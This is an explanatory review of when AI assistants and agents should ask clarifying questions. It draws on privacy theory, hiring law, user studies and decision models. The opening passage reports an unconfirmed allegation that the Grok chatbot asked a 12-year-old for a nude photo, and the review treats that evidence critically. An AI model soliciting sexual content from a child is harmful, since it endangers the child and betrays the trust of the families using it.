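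The story is plausible, but it rests on one witness's account. CBC's report establishes what Nasser said, and she was in the car, but she has no recording of the original remark, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Accused of Asking Nudes From Minor*. Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request* describes a later exchange, which she did film, in which Grok said that it had "probably" asked for a nude. This is weak evidence, because chatbots readily agree with what a user has just suggested. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the event in its monitor of AI incidents, but its entry, *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the allegation and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

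No task depended on the answer to either question, so neither was a clarifying question. Such questions should therefore be easier to prevent than most. The maker of a toy for young children can rule out sexual questions altogether, without judging each conversation. Preventing them in a car is harder, because adults and children share it and the assistant may not know who is speaking. It could ask, "How old are you?", but that also requests personal information, and a child can give a false answer. A safer default is to leave out intimate questions unless an adult has chosen a service that needs them.

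### How the setting changes a question

Asking someone's age is reasonable when the answer determines a drug dose but intrusive when the person is booking a table. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity accounts for this difference. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people share it, not on whether it is kept secret or even controlled.

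The theory describes any flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. When a mother tells a pharmacy's chatbot that her son is six, she shares his age in confidence so that the pharmacy can work out a safe dose. If a restaurant's chatbot asks for the boy's age, the kind of information is the same, but the recipient and the reason are different. The restaurant's chatbot could find out what it needs to know by asking whether she will need a high chair.

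The terms still matter after the mother answers. If the pharmacy passes the boy's age to a toy company, the pharmacy breaks the norms under which she gave it, even though the question was proper. So the system, or the people who run it, must consider both whether a question is relevant to the task and where the answer will go.

It is harder to judge whether a question is appropriate when a general chatbot asks it, because one conversation can cover several settings. A woman might ask about a medicine, then book a dinner, then ask for help with a job application. Asking whether she is pregnant would be sensible for the medicine but out of place for the other two. If the chatbot later mentions her answer in the application, it has moved medical information into a setting where it doesn't belong, even though it asked nothing new.

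A common objection to contextual integrity is that it relies on existing norms, and people have few settled norms about talking to machines. Existing norms can also be bad, as when employers routinely asked women about their plans to marry. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a warning sign, but one that can be justified if the new practice serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. A medical chatbot that asks every patient about violence at home might pass this test even if local doctors seldom ask, provided the answers reach someone who can help.

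### Job interviews

Hiring is a useful example because officials have written down many of the norms about questions. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer may not ask applicants before a job offer whether they have a disability, or how severe it is. It may ask whether they can perform the job's duties, with or without a reasonable accommodation such as a special chair.

Federal law doesn't ban every other personal question, but the EEOC advises employers to avoid asking about matters such as race, religion, pregnancy and family plans, because the answers are rarely needed to judge whether someone can do the job and a rejected applicant can cite the question as evidence of discrimination. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally bars employers from asking about health before offering an applicant work. Exceptions include questions about whether the applicant needs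 adjustments for the interview and whether they can do something essential to the job.

In most cases, the employer has a legitimate need that a narrower question would meet.

| Question to avoid | What the employer needs to know | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a bad back?" | Whether the applicant can do the lifting | "Can you lift 20-kilogram boxes, with or without an accommodation?" |
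| "Do you have small children?" | Whether the applicant can work the hours | "Can you work every other Saturday?" |
| "Where are you from originally?" | Whether the employer may legally hire the applicant | "Are you authorised to work in this country?" |
| "How old are you?" | Whether the applicant meets a legal minimum age | "Are you at least 18?" |

The narrower question also has to go to everyone, since asking only women about Saturdays would be unequal questioning.

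Whether a question is appropriate also depends on when it is asked and who sees the answer. In the United States, an employer that has made a conditional job offer may ask about health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. By then, the answer can no longer quietly influence who gets an offer, and if the employer withdraws the offer, the applicant can see what changed and challenge the decision. Similarly, an employer may collect data on race to monitor whether its hiring is fair, and the EEOC suggests using a separate form that is kept from the people who choose whom to hire.

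An AI interviewer could avoid every question on a list of forbidden questions and still break the norms behind them through its follow-ups. Suppose an applicant says, "I took two years off after my last job." An interviewer told to pursue vague answers would naturally ask, "What happened during those two years?" The question doesn't mention health or family, but an honest reply might be that she had cancer or a baby. A careful human interviewer would instead ask, "What have you done since then to keep your skills up to date?"

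## What do questions cost the people who answer them?

Even an unbiased and appropriate question places a burden on the person who answers it. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to book him a train to his sister's wedding. Answering its questions takes time and effort, and a question can also interrupt him or delay the booking. If he leaves to iron a shirt and the assistant stops to ask about seats, he will come back to find nothing booked. After several questions, he may get annoyed and book the train himself. Questions can also make him check the result less carefully. Once the assistant has asked whether he wants a window or an aisle seat, he may approve the booking without noticing that the train arrives after the ceremony.

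### Time and effort

The earlier controlled evidence comes from web search. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look for information on set topics, such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and bookmark the relevant pages. Some used an ordinary search page, while others saw a question above the results, with up to five answers to click. If they clicked an answer, the search engine added it to their query and searched again. They could also ignore the question and type a new search.

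The questions were good, middling or poor. A good one was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and its answers included the city in Washington. A middling one asked whether the person needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People clicked an answer to about 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

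In some sessions, a question appeared with every search, and its quality varied. In others, the researchers showed only questions of one quality and hid the rest.

| What people saw | Session length | Relevant pages found | Relevant pages per minute | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 67 s | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Good questions only | 90 s | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Middling questions only | 56 s | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.63 |
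| Poor questions only | 69 s | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| A question every time, at least one good | 109 s | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.32 |
| A question every time, at least one poor | 102 s | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.17 |

People who saw only good questions searched for longer than people who saw none, but they found more and were the most satisfied. When every search came with a question, people searched for even longer, and they found fewer relevant pages per minute than with no questions. Of the people who saw only good questions, 72% said the experience had been helpful, compared with 22% of those who saw only poor ones.

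These figures are weak evidence at best. Sessions varied widely, and the paper marks none of the differences in session length, pages found or satisfaction as statistically significant. The table also shows people finding more pages with poor questions than with no questions, which would be odd if the effect were real.

Zou and colleagues also found that a good question only partly made up for an earlier poor one. When another poor question followed the first, average satisfaction was 2.97 and 48% of helpfulness ratings were positive. When a good question followed instead, satisfaction was 3.04 and 56% of helpfulness ratings were positive. Both satisfaction scores were below the 3.33 average for people who saw no questions. People found about 2.6 relevant pages in both cases.

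A poor question also seems to make people less willing to engage with the next one. When a search page carried a good question, people spent 31 seconds on it if the previous question had also been good, but 18 seconds if the previous one had been poor. The researchers suggest that a bad first impression may last for the whole session, which would make the first question the most important to get right.

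People can ignore a question on a search page and read the results, but a chatbot may not answer until they reply. This wait doesn't necessarily put them off. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 people as they asked chatbots about their own health problems, including migraines, knee pain and tinnitus. One chatbot had instructions to ask at least four questions before it answered. Participants valued being asked for details, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

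The researchers, who work at Google, then had 130 people try two chatbots in random order: an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. People preferred the version that asked, rating it higher for helpfulness and, more surprisingly, for how efficiently it answered their questions. Answering a few questions may be quicker than making a second attempt when the first answer doesn't fit.

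Some of the preference may come from the layout. The version that asked questions showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so people could stop replying once they had what they needed. This would be a simple way to reduce the burden of answering questions in other chatbots too.

### Interruptions

A question burdens people more if it interrupts other work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional programmers who did their normal work for five days with an assistant that suggested code improvements unprompted. These suggestions were not clarifying questions, but each one similarly interrupted the programmers and called for a decision.

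Timing made a large difference. Programmers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had recorded a finished piece of work (a "commit"). They opened only 31% of those that came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and actively dismissed 62%. One programmer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

The offers most like clarifying questions were those the assistant made after judging an instruction to be ambiguous. Programmers opened 46% of these, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. One programmer was surprised to learn that "simplify" wasn't a clear enough instruction. These percentages are based on only 35 offers. The number of active users fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the people who minded the offers most may be missing from the later figures.

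Frequency matters as well as timing. *Need Help?* (2024) compared two versions of a programming assistant, one of which waited less time between suggestions. Programmers saw far more suggestions from that version but copied fewer into their code, an average of 2.1 compared with 3.1.

A coding agent that asks a question usually stops working until it gets a reply. This pause matters more if the user has stepped away. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers, the typical turn of Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten ended within a minute and a half. Someone who gets a question after 20 seconds is probably still watching. But about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and a question that comes up 40 minutes into a job may go unanswered until the user returns.

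The two main sources of field data differ on whether Claude Code asks questions more often than its users interrupt it. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, developers interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while the agent asked in roughly 3%. It asked at about the same rate whether developers wrote the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog summary by the software company Cosmic. The two groups of users differ, and the 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, so neither the 3% nor the 16.4% is a general rate.

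There is less field data on what users think of the questions, but the data does show that an agent that doesn't ask can also be a burden. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical context or to correct it (32%). A question at the right moment could have prevented some of these interruptions and saved the user from having to watch for the mistake. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

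Experienced users seem to want fewer routine stops. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They apparently still paid attention but preferred to step in when something went wrong. Anthropic's default settings require approval for every action, so part of the change may just be people turning off a setting they dislike.

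### Annoyance

There is less evidence on how often questions annoy people, and very little on whether the annoyance makes them leave. Borah and colleagues came closest to measuring it. In their survey, 50 Americans made 230 judgements of replies to messages from public chat logs, each time comparing a direct answer, a practical question and a curiosity question. For a message from someone afraid to change careers, the practical question was whether the user would like a straightforward answer, and the curiosity question was what would be hardest to give up in the current job and what a new career might make possible.

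People mostly preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the curiosity question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or talking about the subject. Questions that invited people to examine their own assumptions or consider other possibilities did best, and questions about causes did worst. People were also more open to questions in reply to requests for advice or for help with creative work or research than in reply to requests for an explanation.

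The researchers then classified the curiosity questions as useful or not. A question counted as useful to a participant if it made them curious, seemed at least acceptable to ask, and didn't feel "annoying, burdensome, invasive, or unsafe". Of the 93 questions, 18 were rated useful and 39 not useful by a majority of at least two-thirds, and the other 36 had no such majority either way.

A question could fail simply because it was dull, so the 39 questions didn't necessarily all annoy people. The survey also combined annoyance and feeling unsafe in a single yes-or-no item, so a "yes" could mean that someone found the question a waste of time or felt that it pried.

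The survey was also somewhat biased against clarifying questions. Participants read a stranger's message, so they had no problem of their own to solve. They saw the question but never the better answer it might have led to, and the direct answer was always the first of the three options. In Sayres and colleagues' studies, people asked about their own health, saw how the chatbot used their replies, and preferred the chatbot that asked clarifying questions. People may dislike questions mainly when they can't see how answering will help them.

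None of this shows how many questions an assistant can ask before someone gives up on it. Zou and colleagues' participants spent less time on a page after a poor question, but they were doing a paid task, so they had more reason to finish than a customer who can close the window at any time.

### Less careful checking

People can notice and complain about the drawbacks described so far, but they probably don't notice the one that Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured in *Is That Clear?*. The researchers tested whether clarifying questions change how carefully people check the answer that follows.

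The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, a smart lock, a trip to New York, an apartment, a car, or a restaurant for a group dinner. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a free choice. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

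Half of the participants got the assistant's answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance to be similar in length and structure. The answer followed a participant's preference if they had stated one, and otherwise the researchers picked one of the two options at random.

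Each person received one correct answer and two that broke a requirement. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so anyone who compared the two could find the error. Participants then either accepted the answer or chose parts to change.

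| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

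All of these differences are statistically significant. Effect sizes are often given in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. People who had answered questions spent less time reading (0.54 standard deviations) and evaluating (0.42). They accepted 60% of all answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group (0.38). The rise in satisfaction works out at about 0.3. The reading and evaluation times exclude the time spent answering questions, so people may not have saved any time overall.

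Participants missed errors more often in the part of an answer that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of answers with an error in that part, compared with 43% of answers with an error in the other part. They also described the error less often when they requested changes, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel a matter is settled once they have discussed it with the assistant, or they may see that the answer follows their preference and read no further. For example, a plan to fit the lock yourself looks right if that is what you asked for, even if the bracket will arrive too late. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every answer followed people's stated preferences.

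Some of the extra acceptance came from options that suited people better, rather than from carelessness. Without questions, the assistant guessed people's preferences at random, and participants requested a different option out of personal preference in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that got questions. The study also doesn't establish whether questions made people less likely to notice errors. When the researchers pointed out the errors at the end, the group without questions said they had noticed 50% of them and the group with questions said 40%, but this difference could be due to chance.

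Questions changed how willing people were to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but didn't make them worse at telling the two apart. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

Whether that does harm depends on how many errors the questions prevent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers contain an error when the assistant doesn't ask, and people accept 39% of those, or about 8. If people accept 52% of wrong answers when the assistant does ask, the questions must prevent about a quarter of the errors, leaving 15, to make up for the weaker checking and keep the number accepted at about 8.

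Some questions easily do that. In the *SWE-Clar* programming experiment, asking nearly halved one model's failures. But questions help with missing information, and the errors in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were failures to follow requirements the user had already stated. Asking a user whether they want to fit their own lock doesn't help the assistant remember the deadline.

### Why satisfaction scores can't settle the matter

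Developers often judge clarifying questions by how satisfied users are. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the more satisfied group also accepted more wrong answers. Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the errors, so someone who had accepted a wrong answer had no reason to mark the assistant down. Satisfaction scores don't reflect errors that users fail to notice, and clarifying questions may make users less likely to notice them.

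Asking people whether they trust the assistant would not have revealed the problem. The two groups' general trust in it did not differ significantly, although 81% of the people who got questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more. People's accounts of their own habits are not very reassuring either. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI, but even without questions, participants accepted 39% of the wrong answers.

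Older evidence suggests that questions can please people without helping them. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a research survey, describes a study of spoken searches in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. People also rated Sayres and colleagues' health chatbot as more helpful, but we can't tell from their ratings whether it gave them better advice, or whether they would have noticed if it gave bad advice.

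A better test is to plant known errors, as Zheng and colleagues did, and count how many people accept them with and without questions. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error that broke a stated requirement, but only one found a factual error, which they could detect only by checking a source. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors, so it may understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because participants didn't have to use the lock or apartment they accepted, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

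Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should double-check the parts of an answer that it has asked about, since users are likely to check those parts least. It could also ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements before accepting it. This adds another question to answer, so they recommend saving it for points where a mistake would matter. They warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", because people might think it needs no more attention.

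### Who bears more of the burden

These studies provide little evidence about people who may find questions harder to answer. Zheng and colleagues recruited only people whose first language was English, and 82 of Zou and colleagues' 89 participants were native speakers. Sayres and colleagues excluded questions about mental health from their comparison of the two chatbots, so their results may not hold for people in distress. None of these experiments compared disabled people with others.

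Borah and colleagues found that women were slightly more likely than men to find the curiosity questions annoying or burdensome, and that people aged 45 to 54 were less likely to think the assistant should ask a follow-up question. The researchers caution against reading much into either difference because the study had only 50 participants.

Some studies report that answering questions is little burden, but this may not hold for other people or other kinds of questions. Only 17% of the people who got questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment agreed that answering them took extra effort. These participants were fluent speakers, and each question gave them two options to choose from.

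## How can a system decide whether a question is worth asking?

A system should ask a question if the improvement it expects from the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks for AI agents, states this rule and lists three drawbacks: the interruption, the delay while waiting for a reply, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. The rule is hard to apply because the system has to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter.

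### What an answer is worth

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant, "Send flowers to Anna," and both her sister and a colleague are called Anna. Flowers for the right Anna are worth 10 to her, and flowers for the wrong one are worth −5. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she means her sister. If it guesses her sister, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If it asks and she answers, the flowers go to the right person, which is worth 10. The answer adds 6, so the question is worth asking if she values avoiding the interruption at less than 6.

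At 90/10 odds, guessing is worth 8.5 and the limit falls to 1.5. In general, the gain from asking is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the difference between a right and a wrong result, which is 15 here, so stakes matter as much as doubt. If she is sending her medical results, and sending them to the wrong Anna is worth −100, a guess at 90/10 odds is worth −1. The assistant should then ask even if being asked is worth almost −11 to her.

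Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information. Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III used it to rank clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). A system estimates how likely each possible answer is and how good the result would be given that answer, then averages these values, weighted by likelihood. Asking "Which Anna?" adds 6 at 60/40 odds. Asking "Is it her birthday?" adds nothing if the assistant would order the same bouquet either way, even if it is unsure of the date.

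The figure is an upper limit because it assumes a perfect answer. If the woman misreads the question 5% of the time and the flowers go to the wrong Anna, asking is worth 9.25 instead of 10. It may be worth even less when the system suggests an answer, since people tend to confirm whatever a chatbot proposes.

Pu and colleagues used a rough version of this calculation to decide which details to remove from their tasks. A language model rated how likely a task was to fail without each detail and how easily an agent could guess it, and they prioritized details that were critical and hard to guess. They then checked these choices by running agents on the incomplete tasks. On one group of tasks, letting Claude Opus 4.5 ask questions raised its success rate by 13 percentage points when one detail was missing and by 42 when two were.

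### Users who leave

So far, we have assumed that the woman always answers. Suppose instead that 30% of users leave when the assistant asks a question, and that the value for a user who leaves is 0. Asking is then worth at most 0.7 × 10 = 7.

| Chance that the guess is right | Value of guessing | Value of asking if everyone answers | Value of asking if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
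| 90% | 8.5 | 10 | 7 |

When the system's best guess is 60% likely to be right, asking is better than guessing if the penalty for asking is less than 3. With no penalty for asking, the two are equally good when the guess is 80% likely to be right, and guessing is better at 90%.

*Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ai, 2021) describes an early system that accounted for the risk of asking an irrelevant question. One model ranked possible answers to a user's problem, and another ranked possible questions. A third used the top-ranked answers and questions to choose whether to answer or ask. This third model learned by trial and error, receiving up to 1 point for an answer, 0.21 for a relevant question, and −0.79 for an irrelevant one.

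Wang and Ai tested the system on customer-support conversations from a Microsoft forum. The system had to pick the real answer from 100 candidates, and a simulated user left if it asked too many irrelevant questions.

| Strategy | Right answers if users leave at the first bad question | Right answers if users tolerate two |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Always ask once | 75.3% | 82.0% |
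| Predict from the conversation whether a question is needed | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Weigh the best question against the best answer | 77.8% | 82.0% |

Under the third strategy, the system often asked a bad question because a question was needed and it had no better one. Comparing the actual question with the actual answer avoided some of these mistakes. The comparison made no difference with tolerant users, because a bad question rarely drove them away.

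In a follow-up, *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2021), Wang and Ai added a limit on how many questions, good or bad, a user would answer. They also reran the Microsoft test without that limit. When users left at the first bad question, a system that always asked once gave fewer right answers than one that never asked (38% compared with 40%). When users tolerated two bad questions, it gave more (46%).

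The simulated users left according to a fixed rule, and the bad questions were chosen at random from other conversations. A language model's bad questions are usually on topic, so they may be harder to detect and less likely to drive people away. The 30% in the example is the hardest number to replace with a real one, because there is so little evidence on when real users give up.

### A price on attention

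Most people who get a needless question probably answer it and are slightly worse off. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, published a way to measure that smaller cost in October 2026. They set an "interruption budget", a cap on the number of questions per task, and gave each question a cost:

cost = 1 + effort + avoidability

Effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1, based on a language model's ratings. Effort is high if the question is hard to understand or answer. Avoidability is low only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. In one of the paper's examples, one agent asks a customer to confirm their only order, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. If both questions are easy to read (an effort of 0.1) and avoidability is 0.8 for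 the first and 0.1 for the second, their penalties are 1.9 and 1.2.

The value of a whole session to the user is then

utility = reward − λ × total cost

where the reward is the score for the task and λ (lambda) is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. An impatient user has a high λ.

Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations to test the measure. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75% of the judgments where they chose one. The length of the questions predicted their choices little better than chance. People may therefore mind pointless questions more than long ones, although these annotators were reading other people's conversations, not answering the questions themselves.

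Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a cap on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Cap on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward, the paper's headline figure, but agents that asked nothing already earned much of that reward. The last column is therefore a better guide to what a cap gives up. A cap of one question lost half of the gain from asking. The case for a cap of three is stronger, since questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of cost, about half the usual rate. That cap is better for a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of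 cost, and worse for a more patient user.

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. A method much like the rule at the start of this section, which allowed a question only when the estimated information gain exceeded a threshold, didn't reduce it at all. In a follow-up with a fixed cap, three GPT models also chose worse questions with this method than without it. The rule depends on estimates that models don't yet make well, though it may be sound in theory.

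A simpler check worked better. Before each question, the agent reviewed a verbatim record of what the user had already said, then approved, replaced or dropped the question. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the questions rated least valuable and 5% of those rated most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

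Some models gained much more from asking than others. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The best cap was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five, so no single limit would suit every model.

These results also came from simulated users, who mostly revealed details only when asked. With GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one, the review raised the reward by 11.7 points for these users but lowered it by 2.5 for more forthcoming ones. In the shopping tasks, even uncapped models learned only 31% of what the shopper wanted. Failing to ask the right questions was a bigger problem there than asking too many.

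### Filtering out needless questions

A coding agent can sometimes test whether an answer matters before asking for it. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. Suppose a developer wants a program that lists customers by how much they have spent. The answer to "Should I use a loop or a built-in sort?" won't change the list, but the answer to "Should refunds count?" can.

The method first generates many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, a model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and the system runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs in each group produce the same result and that result differs between the groups. It requires agreement within each group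 because a bug can also make two programs differ. The agent then asks the surviving questions one at a time, skipping any that earlier replies have made unnecessary.

The researchers tested four models on 499 programming tasks, 80 of which were complete and needed no questions. On average, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched one that the benchmark listed as needed, and it asked 38% of the needed questions. When the same models decided for themselves, the figures were 42% and 19%. CONTRA therefore mainly helped agents ask more of the needed questions without raising the share of unnecessary ones. More than half of its questions still matched nothing on the list, although some of those may have been reasonable questions missing from the benchmark.

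The test shows whether an answer changes the program but not how much the change matters, so a question about a case that comes up once a year passes as easily as one about the program's main purpose. The test also works only where a system can easily try out both answers, which an assistant can't do when it has to choose which of two Annas to send flowers to.

### When to ask, and whose question comes first

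An answer is worth less once an agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit for its value in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. If 40% of the work already depends on the missing detail and can't be undone, the answer is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. In the flower example, a question worth 6 would then be worth at most 3.6.

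To measure the decline, the researchers removed a detail from each task and then gave it to the agent at a set point, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often agents completed a task in at least one of three attempts when the missing detail was the goal (such as what to produce) or an input (such as which file to use).

| When the agent got the detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
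|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent should therefore ask about the goal almost immediately, but it can look for the right file before asking about it. These figures cover only one group of tool-use tasks, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of detail, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the paper's code repair results, learning a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

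Gulati and colleagues also let three models from 2025 choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the goal, the two models that asked did so far too late. Newer models may do better.

A person who runs several agents at once also has to choose which question to answer first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of two coding agents. One needs to know which time zone a sales report should use, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine two discounts. In their mathematical model, each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or get on with other work. They prove that scoring each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because answering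 one question delays the answers to the others. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records and, if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. After two failures, the answer is probably not in the records, and a third search has only a 10% chance of finding it. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much pairs of tasks would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

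### Guesses favour the majority

All of these methods aim for the best average result, and a system can achieve that while serving a minority badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this problem in a mathematical model that they presented in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. Each user has a number of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals differ from their group now and then. The system knows how common each pattern is but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about some preferences and guesses the rest. The user's score is

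U = n − k − B

where n is the number of preferences, k the number of questions and B the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a mistake.

Suppose a travel assistant has to settle three choices, and each one it gets right without asking scores a point. Nine in ten travellers want the expensive option every time, and the tenth always wants the cheap one. If the assistant always guesses "expensive", nine travellers score 3 and one scores 0, an average of 2.7. If it asks about the first choice, it learns which group the traveller belongs to and gets the other two right, so everyone scores 2. Guessing gives the higher average, but the traveller on a budget gets nothing they want. With 30 choices, asking one question would raise the average from 27 to 29, so even a system designed only to maximise the average would ask.

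Park and colleagues then add a number, γ (gamma), for how much the system's designer dislikes inequality:

W = 1/(1 − γ) × the expected sum of U^(1 − γ) over all users

When γ is 0, welfare (W) is the sum of everyone's scores. As γ approaches 1, maximising W becomes equivalent to maximising the product of the scores. For the ten travellers, never asking gives a product of 0 because one of them scores 0, while asking once gives 1,024 because all ten score 2. As γ grows further, W comes to depend only on the worst-off users.

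The main result is that as a designer cares more about inequality, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall. Because people vary, somebody will always disagree with every guess. That person scores 0 however many questions the system asks, since each question subtracts the point it secures. More questions also put more people in this position, because one combination of preferences scores 0 for every possible set of replies, compared with only one in total when the system asks nothing.

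The fall depends on counting a question as heavily as a mistake. The researchers also tested their ideas on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as only 0.3 of a mistake. Four questions gave the best average result. The best number rose to nine when γ was 5 and to all ten when γ was 10, and it didn't fall again. If questions are easy to answer, concern for people with unusual tastes is a reason to ask more questions.

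This also matters for interruption budgets. Zhang and colleagues report average rewards, so the points lost to a cap may have come mostly from customers with unusual needs. But Park and colleagues assume that every user finds questions equally burdensome. If people with unusual needs also find questions harder to answer, perhaps because they are working in a second language, asking more will help them less than the model predicts.

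### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules are much less exact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) advises the assistant to ask "as appropriate" and to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent". This advice covers how much a wrong guess would matter, but not the drawbacks of asking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe rules added in September 2025, under which agents should stay within an agreed scope and prefer actions they can reverse. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* mentions no change to the advice on questions.

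Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists an earlier version of the rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and classes it as a guideline, the lowest level of authority. Stating an assumption can be better than asking when a mistake is easy to fix. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'll send these to your sister in an hour unless you tell me otherwise." If the assumption has a 60% chance of being right, and having to correct it lowers the value of the result from 10 to 8, the average value is 9.2. Stating the assumption is then better than asking any question that lowers the value by more than 0.8. This approach fails if the user doesn't read the message in time.

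Anthropic's instruction that Claude should attempt an answer before asking reduces the harm when users leave without replying, because they already have an answer. At 90/10 odds, if 30% of users leave after getting the best guess, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 9.55, compared with 8.5 for guessing alone. This works only when the assistant can revise its answer, which it can't do if it has already sent flowers, for example. The 2025 limit of one question per response was a kind of interruption budget, but a long conversation could still contain dozens of questions.

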